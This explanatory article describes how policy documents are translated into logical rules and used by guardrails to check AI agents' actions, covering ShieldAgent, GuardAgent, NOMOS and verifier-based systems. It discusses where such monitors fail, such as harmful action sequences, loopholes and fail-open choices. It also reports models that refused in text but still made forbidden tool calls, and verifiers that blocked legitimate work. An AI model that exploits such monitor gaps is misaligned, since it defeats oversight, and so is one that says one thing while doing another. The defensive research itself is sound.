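# Extracting Safety Rules from Policy Documents and Checking AI Agents with Probabilistic Logic

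## What it means to check an agent against a written policy

Checking an AI agent against a written policy means comparing what the agent does with rules an organisation has written in ordinary prose. Airlines have fare conditions, hospitals have rules on who may open which record, and the software company GitLab has a public handbook that covers, among other topics, how to handle confidential data. These documents were written for people, so researchers now try to convert them into a form that a program can apply to each of an agent's actions, usually by having a language model translate the prose into logical rules.

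In this literature, an *agent* is a language model that acts in an environment by calling tools, querying databases or clicking on web pages, and receives the results. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one run of an agent as the user's request, the available tools, and a sequence of actions, each with the observation that follows it. This sequence is called the *trajectory*. A *guardrail* is a separate system that inspects the agent's actions and allows or blocks them without changing the agent. Some guardrails examine a trajectory after the run has ended, which helps an auditor but cannot stop any action in that run. Others use the history so far to judge the agent's proposed next action before it runs.

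### Why filters for text fall short

Most earlier guardrails judge text. Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, sorts prompts and replies into safety categories. But an agent's action may be a click on a button, which can break a rule without containing anything offensive. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop that must not sell alcohol to minors. Whether a click breaks that rule depends on the customer's age and the item.

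An agent can also refuse a request in its text and still take the forbidden action, so a filter that sees only the text would miss the violation. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, put six models through jailbreak scenarios in six regulated fields, with mock tools for each. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, they counted 219 cases in which a model refused in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway.

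Harm can also come from a series of actions that are harmless individually. For example, one failed login does no damage, but a long series of them locks the account. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an attack study in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90% of the time. They acknowledge that their own checks can miss such sequences because each check covers only one call.

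Zheng and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 averaged 46.5% accuracy on three collections of complete trajectories, compared with 83.0% for their own guard model, which they had trained on agent runs. On one of their two collections of single steps, however, Llama Guard 3 scored higher than their model, 82.2% to 73.8%.

### One rule from the GitLab handbook

GitLab's handbook forbids users to access, modify, delete or pass on confidential information without authorisation. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, the best-known system of this kind, use that sentence as a worked example and derive from it a rule about deletion:

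(confidential AND NOT authorised) IMPLIES NOT delete

In words, the rule is that the agent must not delete confidential data if the user is not authorised. The three names are *predicates*, statements that are true or false at a given step. *Confidential* and *authorised* are state predicates because they describe the situation. *Delete* is an action predicate, which is true at a step if the agent proposes a deletion.

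"Implies" has a narrower meaning in logic than in speech. "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it counts as true whenever P is false. The GitLab rule therefore holds whenever the data is public or the user is authorised. In either case, the rule does not forbid a deletion, though it does not recommend one either.

A *world* assigns true or false to every predicate. Three predicates allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds, and only one breaks the rule, the world where confidential is true, authorised is false and delete is true. At any moment the situation fixes the state predicates, which leaves two worlds, one with the deletion and one without. ShieldAgent reaches its verdict by comparing two such worlds.

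### Rules about order

A world describes a single moment, but many policies concern order, such as requiring permission before a deletion and notice after it. Chen and colleagues therefore use linear temporal logic over finite traces, where a *trace* is a sequence of worlds, one per step. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits this logic to De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), who adapted it from Pnueli's 1977 logic for infinite sequences. The finite version fits because an agent's run ends. A trajectory becomes a trace once a person or program has determined whether each predicate is true at each step.

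Four operators do most of the work. Their usual truth conditions, which *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) sets out step by step, come to this:

- *Always* φ is true at a step if φ is true there and at every later step.
- *Eventually* φ is true if φ is true there or at some later step.
- *Next* φ is true if another step follows and φ is true at it.
- φ *until* ψ is true if ψ is true there or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

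Take a run of four steps in which an agent tidies up a project, with one more action predicate, *notify*, for telling the owner.

| Step | What happens | confidential | authorised | delete | notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the project | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | The agent asks for permission | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | Permission is there; the agent deletes | true | true | true | false |
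| 4 | The agent tells the owner | true | true | false | true |

Under an *always*, the GitLab rule must hold at every step of the trace. At steps 1 and 2, its condition is true and the agent deletes nothing, so the implication holds. At steps 3 and 4, the user is authorised, so the condition is false and the implication holds whatever the agent does. The trace therefore satisfies the rule. If the agent had deleted at step 2, the whole trace would have violated the rule, even though the user was authorised at step 3.

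*Eventually* notify is true because of step 4, and would be false if the run stopped after step 3. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that writes temporal rules for tool-using agents, covers both duties like this one and bans. Duties are harder for a step-by-step guardrail to check, because it can catch a breach of a ban when the action happens, but a missing notice becomes a violation only when the run ends.

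*Next* notify is true at step 3 and false at step 4, because no step follows it. Logicians also have a weak form of *next*, which *LeanLTL* (2025) defines as true at the last step of a trace. Suppose a rule says "every deletion requires a notice at the next step". An agent that deletes in its last step breaks this rule under the ordinary (strong) *next* but satisfies it under the weak one.

The last example is "NOT delete *until* authorised". Authorisation first appears at step 3, and the agent deletes nothing at steps 1 and 2, so the trace passes by the standard definition, as in *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014). But Chen and colleagues define *until* so that φ must hold up to and including the step at which ψ first becomes true. By their wording the trace fails, because the agent deletes at step 3.

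The printed GitLab rule has no temporal operator, so strictly it applies only to the first step of a trace. ShieldAgent repeats the check for each new action, which has the same effect as putting *always* in front of the rule.

### Extract, ground, decide, enforce

Any system that checks agents against a prose policy has to do four things. It must *extract* rules from the document, *ground* the predicates by working out from what it can observe which are true or how probable each one is, *decide* whether the proposed action is acceptable under the rules, and *enforce* that decision. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) divide the work into specification, verification and enforcement, and judge the pipeline fragile at every stage. Verification is worth splitting into grounding and deciding, because a language model that judges a case in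 one step has to determine both the facts and what follows from them under the policy. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PL-Guard* that when such a verdict is wrong, it is hard to tell which of the two was at fault.

Extracting rules from a policy is uncertain because prose is ambiguous. "Authorisation" in a handbook might mean the owner's consent, an entry in an access list or an email from a manager. The extracted formula has a single predicate, *authorised*, and the person or machine that wrote it either chose a meaning or left it open.

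Grounding is uncertain because the guardrail has incomplete information. Sometimes a database field records whether a file is confidential, but often a classifier or language model has to infer this from the contents of a page, and it is sometimes wrong.

When the rules are exact and the facts are definite, checking an action is a calculation, and the same input always gives the same verdict. That changes if the designers attach weights to the rules, accept probabilities for the facts or leave the judgement to a language model. With weights or probabilities, someone also has to choose a threshold, and a small change in a weight or probability can reverse the verdict for actions close to it.

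Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe an enforcement cycle that many systems share. The monitor suspends the proposed tool call and works out the state that would result. If that state is acceptable, the call runs and the monitor records the new state. If not, the monitor blocks the call, discards the projected state and returns a message so that the agent can try something else. The monitor can stop only the calls that pass through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses an old computer security term, *complete mediation*, for the requirement that no request may bypass the check. Designers must also decide what happens if the checking code itself crashes. The checks that Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built in *Reason Less, Verify More* let the call through, to avoid needless blocking,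 but a bank might well prefer to block it.

### Doubt about a rule and doubt about a fact

Suppose a guardrail reports an 80% chance that a deletion violates GitLab's policy. This could mean that the rule is certainly right and there is an 80% chance that the file is confidential, or that the file is certainly confidential and there is a 20% chance that the rule misstates the handbook. Doubt about the file can be resolved by inspecting it again, but doubt about the rule requires rereading the handbook or asking whoever wrote it.

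The errors spread differently as well. A misread file spoils one verdict, while a misread sentence in the handbook spoils every verdict that depends on it, and always in the same direction. (A classifier with a blind spot can do that too, but one can look for the blind spot with labelled files.)

In ShieldAgent, Chen and colleagues give each rule a weight in a Markov logic network, because some rules may be inaccurate or matter less than others, and treating all of them as absolute could cause many false alarms. But they don't weight the facts, and every state predicate is set to either true or false. They acknowledge that these assignments are sometimes wrong, and partly address this by adding "physical rules", which link facts to one another. For example, private data always counts as "red data" in GitLab's classification, so an assignment that makes a file private but not red must contain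 a mistake.

PL-Guard and the system of Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the policy fixed and assign probabilities to the facts, instead of assigning weights to the rules. PL-Guard judges single exchanges with a chatbot, not the runs of an agent. Rule weights and fact probabilities both make a verdict less absolute, so it is easy to mistake one for a substitute for the other.

### False alarms and misses

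A guardrail produces a *false positive* when it flags something safe and a *false negative* when it passes something unsafe. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe cases that it flags. *Recall* is the share of unsafe cases that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. A guardrail that blocks everything has perfect recall but is useless, so recall means little without the false positive rate.

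When violations are rare, most of a guardrail's alarms can be false even if it has high recall and a low false positive rate. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are unsafe, and the guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 18 of the 20 unsafe actions but also stops 49 of the 980 safe ones, so nearly three out of four alarms are false.

Leaving the language model out of the check does not solve this problem. Reddy and colleagues tested four hand-written checks on an airline's customer-service agent. One, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, fired 161 times and was right every time. Another, also deterministic code, was right 5% of the times it fired.

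Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on the setting. Chatterji and colleagues consider misses worse, since a miss may enable harm while a false alarm is mainly an inconvenience. That seems right for a chatbot, but it is less clear for an agent that orders medicines in a hospital, where a blocked action can hurt someone. One can also compute recall over unsafe actions, broken rules or the requirements in a document, and high recall on one of these does not guarantee high recall on the others.

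### From GuardAgent to the systems of 2026

Xiang and colleagues presented GuardAgent in 2024 as the first guardrail agent built to protect other agents. The operator supplies written safety requests and a description of the agent to be guarded. For each case, a language model reads these along with the agent's input and log, plans the check, and turns the plan into code. An ordinary interpreter runs the code, and the result determines whether the action is allowed. The model uses stored examples from earlier cases to write both the plan and the code.

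One of GuardAgent's two tests uses a hospital database in which physicians, nurses and administrators may each see only certain tables. When an administrator asks for a patient's laboratory results, GuardAgent runs code that compares the tables the agent wants to read with those open to administrators, and it denies the request. The other test has six rules for web agents, such as no car rental without a driving licence. Accuracy was above 98% on the hospital test and above 83% on the web test. The code runs deterministically, but a language model writes new code for every case. The model therefore interprets the policy again at each check, and it may make a mistake in one check but not in the next.

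ShieldAgent, published in March 2025 and revised that November, moved the interpretation of policy ahead of enforcement. Chen and colleagues use a language model to extract the rules once, then store them explicitly with weights, so that people can read and correct them before any agent runs. A model still plans how to establish the facts in each case, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, group ShieldAgent with GuardAgent as systems that keep a model in the enforcement loop.

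Their own system is one of several *deterministic gates*, which block any action that breaks a rule and use no weights or model in the decision. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, while Yu and colleagues compile theirs from the policy text, and the compiled gate decides in microseconds. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for such gates on the grounds that safeguards built on language models make violations less likely but cannot rule them out.

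Solko-Breslin and colleagues object that a gate needs true-or-false inputs. When a classifier supplies the fact, somebody must first choose the probability threshold at which it counts as true. Harmful actions pass if the threshold is too high, and harmless ones are blocked if it is too low. The objection applies to a rule such as "do not share proprietary information", but not to "do not change the number of passengers", which a gate can check against the booking. Reddy and colleagues limit their claims to rules of the second type.

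Probabilistic checks have taken several forms. *GuardAD* (2026) extends the use of weighted rules in a Markov logic network to models that drive cars. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns from past runs how an agent tends to move between states, and uses this to estimate the probability of a future violation. Dantas and colleagues found no other study with a probabilistic basis among their 38, but a later check showed that their search had missed both GuardAgent and ShieldAgent.

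## How a policy document becomes a set of rules

A set of rules translates a policy correctly if the rules and the policy document give the same decision in every state the deployment can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this criterion mutual entailment. Nobody can test it directly, because prose is ambiguous and often gives no definite decision to compare with. In practice a language model translates the policy, and according to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), it may omit a clause, add a rule that the text does not support, or misrepresent a condition. ShieldAgent is a useful example because Chen and colleagues print their prompts and some of the resulting rules.

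### From document to policy blocks

ShieldAgent's extraction starts with two passes by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In the first pass, the model reads the document section by section and splits it into policy blocks. Each block holds one policy and has four fields:

- The *definition* explains the terms the policy uses.
- The *scope* gives the conditions under which it applies, such as a period or a group of users.
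- The *description* is the restriction or guideline itself.
- The *reference* records where in the document the text came from.

Chen and colleagues instruct the model to copy the original wording without summarising it, keep policies separate, and write "None" if the definition or scope is unclear. Each block should make sense on its own because the second pass works from the blocks, not the whole document.

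The block for GitLab's confidentiality rule shows that this can fail. Its scope is all GitLab and user data handled through GitLab's services, and its reference is the handbook's acceptable use policy. But it defines "confidential information" as "unauthorized access, modification, or dissemination of protected data", which is an offence rather than a kind of data. The definition therefore doesn't help anyone decide whether a file is confidential.

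The amount of text the model is given at once also affects the rules it extracts. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline and compares three ways of splitting policy documents. Single sentences gave incomplete rules when a qualification was in a neighbouring sentence. Overlapping windows of several sentences made the model repeat itself. Whole paragraphs worked best.

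### From blocks to rules

In the second pass, GPT-4o turns each block into one or more rules. Chen and colleagues write a rule as a tuple r = [P, T, φ, t], where P is the set of predicates, T an English description, φ the temporal-logic formula and t the rule's type. The model also gives each predicate a name, a short description and some keywords.

There are two types of rules. An *action rule* contains at least one action predicate and specifies when the agent should or should not perform that action. The paper's example is "NOT is_user_authorized IMPLIES NOT delete_data". A *physical rule*, such as "is_private IMPLIES is_red_data", contains only state predicates. It connects facts that different parts of a handbook describe in different words, but it forbids nothing by itself.

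The prompt specifies small rules, so one policy sentence can require several. GitLab's sentence covers accessing, modifying, deleting and passing on confidential information. The printed example covers only deletion, so a complete translation also needs a rule for each of the other three actions.

The prompt also offers the model the operators *always*, *eventually*, *next* and *until*, but none of the three sample rules in the appendix uses them. One is the deletion rule, one forbids creating illegal content, and one forbids sending the user information that is inconsistent with its source. All three are implications about a single moment, so readers cannot tell from them how well the model translates requirements about the order of events.

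### A reversed implication

The prompt for the second pass includes an example of a good translation. For the policy "only authorized users can access personal data", it gives this formula:

(is_authorized AND has_legitimate_need) IMPLIES access_personal_data

This formula is wrong because it adds a condition, legitimate need, that is not in the sentence, and because its implication points in the wrong direction. The sentence means "access IMPLIES authorised", and the table compares the two formulas in all eight worlds.

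| authorised | legitimate need | access | Printed formula | access IMPLIES authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | holds | holds |
| true | true | false | **broken** | holds |
| true | false | true | holds | holds |
| true | false | false | holds | holds |
| false | true | true | holds | **broken** |
| false | true | false | holds | holds |
| false | false | true | holds | **broken** |
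| false | false | false | holds | holds |

The policy is meant to prevent the two worlds in which an unauthorised user gets access, but the printed formula is true in both. It is false only in the world where an authorised user with a legitimate need does not access the data, which is harmless. If an organisation also requires a legitimate need, the correct formula is "access IMPLIES (authorised AND legitimate need)".

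The mistake is easy to make because "authorised users can access the data" grants a permission, which an implication cannot express. An implication means that if one thing is true, another must be, so translating "A can do B" as "A implies B" turns a permission into an obligation. The word "only" adds a restriction, which translates as "if a user accesses the data, that user is authorised".

A guardrail that used the printed formula would not detect the mistake. For an unauthorised user, the formula holds in both worlds that ShieldAgent compares, one with the access and one without, so it does not affect the verdict. For an authorised user with a legitimate need, it counts in favour of access.

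The sample rules in the appendix have the right direction. "(confidential AND NOT authorised) IMPLIES NOT delete" is equivalent to "delete IMPLIES (NOT confidential OR authorised)", with the action on the left. So the bad example in GPT-4o's translation prompt did not spoil those rules. Chen and colleagues do not say whether it affected others.

### One predicate with two names

The GitLab deletion rule has the right logic but names one predicate inconsistently. Its list of predicates contains *user_authorized*, while its formula uses *is_authorized_user*. A human reader can see that these are meant to be the same, but a program that looks up *is_authorized_user* will find no value for it.

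The program checking the rule may stop with an error, which at least reveals the problem. If it treats a missing value as false, "NOT authorised" is always true and the guardrail flags every deletion of confidential data, even by authorised users. If it treats a missing value as true, the rule never flags anything. A language model that writes the checking code might also guess the intended meaning and hide the defect. A program can find this kind of error by comparing the names in each formula with the declared predicates, but that comparison would miss the reversed implication, because all of its names are declared.

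### The refinement loop

The first draft of the rules may misstate the policy or contain predicates that nobody can check. Chen and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps, which they call verifiability refinement and redundancy pruning.

In *verifiability refinement*, GPT-4o examines and revises individual rules. It corrects formulas that depart from the original definitions, splits compound rules, and replaces predicates whose truth can't be determined from the agent's observations and past actions. It also removes unnecessary predicates and renames any that have different meanings in different rules. But the printed prompt doesn't list the tools or data the guardrail will have, so GPT-4o has to rely largely on names and descriptions to judge whether a predicate can be checked.

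To save money, the model can start with the rules that seem vaguest. The *vagueness score* estimates this from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two predicates with similar meanings have embeddings with a high similarity, close to 1. For each predicate p, the method takes the k highest similarities between p and the other predicates of the same type (action or state) and averages them:

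V(p) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k

A rule's score is the highest V(p) among its predicates. Suppose k is 2, and the closest neighbours of *authorised* have similarities of 0.84 and 0.76. *Authorised* then scores 0.80, the average of the two. If the rule's other predicates, *confidential* and *delete*, score 0.65 and 0.50, the rule scores 0.80.

The score is only a rough guide, based on the idea that concrete predicates are usually specialised and therefore unlike the others. *Delete_file* and *delete_folder* are very similar, yet both are easy to check. *Has_legitimate_need* may resemble nothing else in the rule set and so get a low score, though it is much harder to check.

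The score determines only the order in which the algorithm checks the rules. The algorithm puts the rules in a queue, takes the one with the highest score and asks the model whether that rule is verifiable. If not, the model rewrites it, and the algorithm computes a new score and returns the rule to the queue. Each rewrite uses part of a fixed budget. If the budget runs out, the lowest-scoring rules remain in the queue, and these could include a vague rule with an unusual predicate.

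Rewriting rules one at a time can produce duplicates and contradictions, so *redundancy pruning* works on the whole rule set. The algorithm groups similar predicates, and GPT-4o merges those that mean the same thing and updates the rules that use them. The changed rules then go back into the queue. The loop ends when a full round changes nothing or after a maximum number of rounds. Optionally, human experts then review and correct the rules.

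Merging can also lose a requirement. In an example from Datla and colleagues, their system extracted two duties from the EU AI Act for providers who use sensitive personal data to detect bias. Providers must verify and document that other data would not be enough, and they must ensure that their records of processing activities explain why the sensitive data was necessary. The system merged these into one obligation, although a provider could document the check elsewhere and leave it out of those records. When they added this merging step to a pipeline using GPT-5-mini, the share of human-marked passages with at least one matching rule fell from 94% to 89%. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 80% to 82%.

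Chen and colleagues tracked the vagueness of the GitLab rules from round to round by asking GPT-4o to rate each rule, rather than by using the embedding score. GPT-4o had also written and rewritten the rules, so its ratings are weak evidence that anyone else could check the rules.

### Grouping the rules by action

Chen and colleagues' ShieldAgent benchmark has 1,080 rules, but most don't apply to a given action. A rule about purchases, for example, is irrelevant when the agent tries to delete a file. ShieldAgent therefore prepares a *rule circuit* for each action and uses only that circuit when the agent proposes the action.

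To group the rules, the algorithm first links any two state predicates that occur together in a rule or have similar enough embeddings. It then applies spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. If a rule has predicates in two groups, the algorithm merges those groups. Rules that share state predicates from the same group then form a rule cluster.

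Finally, each action gets every cluster that contains at least one rule about it, including the rules in that cluster that do not mention the action. This keeps related facts together. For example, the circuit for deletion may contain the physical rule that private data is red data, if that rule's predicates belong to the same group as *confidential*. Each rule in the circuit then gets a weight, which training adjusts.

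The grouping depends on the system naming the agent's action correctly. If the system labels a click that deletes data as *archive_project*, it may retrieve a circuit without the deletion rule. It would then reach its verdict without that rule, even if the rule had been translated perfectly.

### Which sentences can become predicates

Chen and colleagues call a predicate verifiable if the agent's observations and action history are enough to decide whether it is true. Policies differ widely in how many of their requirements meet a standard like this. Datla and colleagues had a language model judge whether each rule their system extracted could be given an objective pass-or-fail test.

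| Document | Unique rules | Judged testable |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary US guide) | 117 | 43.6% |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 85.7% |

These tests could use many kinds of evidence, including logs, configuration files and signed statements. Only 45 rules across the four documents were testable by examining a system's inputs and outputs, and none of them came from the EU AI Act. A guardrail with access only to an agent's trajectory can therefore check fewer rules than the percentages suggest.

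An agent cannot observe a vague condition such as "legitimate need". A designer could replace it with "the user has an open support ticket for this customer", which a database lookup can confirm. This makes the condition verifiable by changing the policy, since a user can have a ticket without a legitimate need, or a legitimate need without a ticket.

*QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail whose translation step borrows from ShieldAgent's. One of its rules prohibited deleting critical system files. When an agent tried to delete a temporary log file, the guardrail wrongly marked the file as critical, and a later stage had to overrule that decision. A human expert then replaced the question "Is the file critical to system operation?" with a test of whether the file was in one of two system folders and outside the temporary folder. That test is quick and exact,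 but it no longer protects a vital database stored outside those two system folders.

A program cannot check whether an agent acted "promptly" until someone chooses a deadline. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of such a soft rule. Temporal logic over traces does not solve the problem, because it counts steps rather than minutes. "Notify the owner at the next step" has a precise meaning, but a step may take a second or an hour. A 24-hour deadline needs a clock and a predicate such as *more_than_24_hours_since_deletion*.

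"Do not delete the file unless the owner has approved" becomes "NOT approved IMPLIES NOT delete". The reversed version, "approved IMPLIES delete", would require the agent to delete every approved file. To cover behavior over time, "*always* (delete IMPLIES approved)", where *approved* refers to this file at this moment, is better than "NOT delete *until* approved". The *until* version places no restriction on deletions after the first approval, even if the owner withdraws it. It also requires the approval to arrive eventually, so an agent that never receives approval breaks the rule even if it never deletes anything.

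Exceptions to exceptions are harder to turn into rules. In "do not share the record unless the patient agrees, except that staff may share it in an emergency, but not with employers", each qualification reverses the effect of the one before, and the last one could apply to emergencies only or to all sharing. Datla and colleagues give exceptions a separate field in their rule format, but still list nested exceptions among the recurring causes of failure, along with unclear wording about time and the difference between "may", "should" and "shall".

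A policy may forbid sharing "restricted data as defined in section 4". If the policy block does not include section 4, the model has to leave the definition empty or guess it. The reference field in a ShieldAgent block records where the text came from but does not supply the missing definition.

A duty to act, such as "Tell the owner after deleting a file", can be written as "*always* (delete IMPLIES *eventually* notify)". To enforce this rule, a guardrail that consults a circuit only when the agent proposes an action needs an additional check before the run ends.

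Even a policy that refers only to observable facts can be hard to translate if its rules interact. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two simulated customer-service policies from the same benchmark. In the retail policy, eligibility for each procedure depends on a single status field, such as "pending" or "delivered". The airline policy has eligibility rules with alternative conditions, and an agent can combine permitted steps, for example by upgrading a booking and then modifying it. An audit of the retail tasks found two ambiguities in the policy but no task in which an agent could exploit them, whereas airline tasks had exploitable loopholes. The retail tools also contain 32 checks of their own, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the simpler policy.

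### Generating code from the policy

In some systems, the model writes a program for each rule instead of a logical formula. Bhat and colleagues give a strong language model the policy, a description of the task and, if available, a list of the agent's tools. The model returns a short piece of code, called a *verifier*, to check each rule, and a map of when to run each verifier.

In the retail policy, for example, the refund for a cancelled order must go back to the payment source. The verifier for this rule takes the order number, the payment source and the proposed refund destination, and tests whether the last two match. The map attaches the verifier to the tool that cancels orders, so it runs before each cancellation. That link matters because another refund rule in the same policy also allows refunds to a gift card.

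Bhat and colleagues' verifiers can return true or false, or *unknown* if the run does not yet contain the necessary information. ShieldAgent requires every state predicate to be true or false. Allowing *unknown* reflects missing information more accurately, but an unknown result doesn't block anything, because Bhat and colleagues count a run as compliant as long as no rule returns false.

Bhat and colleagues also have a version that uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. For a rule such as one requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, the model writes a formal specification, a verifier, and a proof that the verifier always agrees with the specification. The system accepts the verifier only if the proof succeeds. The proof cannot show that the specification matches the English sentence, so a person still has to compare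 them. The researchers made this comparison for all 20 rules of a telecom policy and found no mismatches.

A faithful translation also reproduces the policy's faults. The telecom policy allows a customer to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark's tasks required exactly 2 GB. An agent completed 32% of the tasks without verifiers and 42% with verifiers based on the policy alone. After Bhat and colleagues examined runs of ten training tasks, added the missing rules to the policy and regenerated the verifiers, the agent completed 71%.

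Vague policies led the verifiers to block some legitimate tool calls. One general safety benchmark, for example, listed "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information" as a failure to avoid, and the verifiers applied such guidance cautiously. The agent's safety score rose from 49% to 58%, but its helpfulness on tasks it could complete safely fell from 98% to 95%.

### What the target language can express

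The language used to write the rules limits which requirements a system can enforce. Yang and colleagues' guardrail uses *Boolean sequents*, each of which lists facts that are currently true and a rule that must follow from them. Their rule against leaks is "NOT (sensitive_info AND publish_content)", or equivalently "sensitive_info IMPLIES NOT publish_content". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses Datalog, a logic language for relations between objects. ProbLog, a related language, adds probabilities.

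*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what. Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, so "only authorised users can access personal data" becomes a rule permitting authorised users, and everyone else is denied by default. This avoids the trap in ShieldAgent's prompt. Cedar can also check a policy against a *schema*, which declares the users, actions, resources and attributes that the policy may use. This check would reject a formula that uses *is_authorized_user* when the schema declares only *user_authorized*.

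A system can also restrict the model to a *closed vocabulary*, a fixed list of predicates that the guardrail can already evaluate. Yu and colleagues check their extracted rules against a fixed predicate vocabulary and the descriptions of the agent's tools. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) restricts the model further, to filling in a fixed form for each sentence. An ordinary program then turns the forms into access rules, each with the identifier of its source sentence.

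| Target language | What it can express | What it cannot express, or not easily |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean sequents | Combinations of facts at one moment | Order, unless a predicate stores what happened earlier |
| Temporal logic over finite traces | Order, bans and duties within a run | Deadlines in hours or days, without a predicate for the clock |
| Datalog | Relations between many objects, and chains of any length, such as data copied from file to file | Probabilities; duties that the agent has yet to fulfil |
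| Cedar | Who may perform which action on which resource, and under what conditions | Earlier events, unless the request includes them; duties to act |
| ProbLog | Much of what Datalog can, with probabilities attached to facts or rules | A yes-or-no verdict, until someone chooses a threshold |
| Lean | Any condition that someone can define exactly, including sums, dates and sequences | Conditions that nobody can define exactly |
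| Closed vocabulary | Combinations of predicates from the list | Any requirement that needs a predicate missing from the list |

More expressive languages are not always better for this purpose, because a person has to read the formal rules to confirm that they match the prose. A policy officer can probably read a Cedar rule after a short introduction, but reading a Lean specification takes training.

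A narrow vocabulary also measurably limits which requests a policy can handle. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the schema first and then the rules. In a test on 316 access requests derived from requirements documents, the generated schema had the vocabulary to express 270, and the policy decided 268 of those correctly. In the same paper, policies generated directly, without the staged process, could express 253 requests but decided only 109 of them correctly.

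## How extracted rules go wrong and how errors are caught

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* proposes two checks on extracted rules, one for omissions and one for misstatements. *Coverage* means that every relevant requirement has at least one rule. *Faithfulness* means that every rule has the same content as the requirement it is meant to encode.

A rule set can have either faithfulness or coverage without the other. A set that contains only the correct GitLab deletion rule is faithful, but it leaves out the other three actions in the handbook's sentence. A set with one rule for each of the four actions, but with every implication reversed, covers the whole sentence and misstates all of it. This second set would still get a perfect score if the check only counted how many requirements have a rule.

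Rules that are too strict are also easier to notice than rules that are missing or too lax, because they block legitimate work and users complain. A missing or too lax rule triggers no alarm and leaves no log entry, so someone has to look for it.

### A compiler with a fixed vocabulary

Yu and colleagues measured how often extracted rules are defective. NOMOS, the compiler behind their deterministic gate, has four passes, and only the second uses a language model.

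1. *Parse*: a program splits the policy into clauses and records where each came from.
2. *Extract*: the model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It does this five times, because its output varies even at the least random setting.
3. *Resolve*: a program checks each candidate, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. *Materialise*: a program writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a log of every repair and rejection.

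A NOMOS rule consists of a condition, the tools it restricts and the source sentence. A *forbidden* rule blocks those tools while the condition is true, and a *precondition* blocks them until it is true. When a fact is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through but a precondition stops it, so the compiler defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

The model picks each rule's conditions from a closed vocabulary of 34 predicates, used for the airline, retail and telecom policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The model can only complete the phrase "block when ...", and a program then determines whether the result is a forbidden rule or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some rules in one domain blocked the permitted case, much like the reversed implication in ShieldAgent's prompt.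 Yu and colleagues found no such rules after they introduced the closed vocabulary.

This moves part of the work back to people, who have to write the code that evaluates each predicate and fill in two tables. The first lists the tools that can change the predicate's value so that the rule stops blocking, such as a login tool for "the user is not authenticated". The second lists the arguments the predicate reads from a tool call.

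### Rules that cannot work

Many candidate rules referred to real tools and conditions but could not have worked. The table shows what happened to all candidates from the airline and retail policies.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks the very tool that would lift the block (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation for read-only tools (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
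| Condition reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| Rule applies to "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **Total with structural defects** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |
| Too few of the five runs produced the rule | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

The drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules is less serious than it looks, because most of the reduction in both domains comes from merging duplicates. Five runs can produce the same rule five times.

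The best example of a structural defect comes from the retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation by finding their account through an email address or through a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool while the user is not authenticated. But the agent authenticates a user by calling one of two lookup tools, and the rule blocks those too. The agent therefore can never authenticate the user, and every tool stays blocked until the conversation ends.

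The first table lists the two lookup tools as the ones that can lift this block, so the program removes them from the tools the rule guards, without interpreting the policy. The rule still applies to the other ten. A reviewer who compared the original candidate with the policy sentence might well have approved it, because the mistake is visible only to someone who knows what the tools do.

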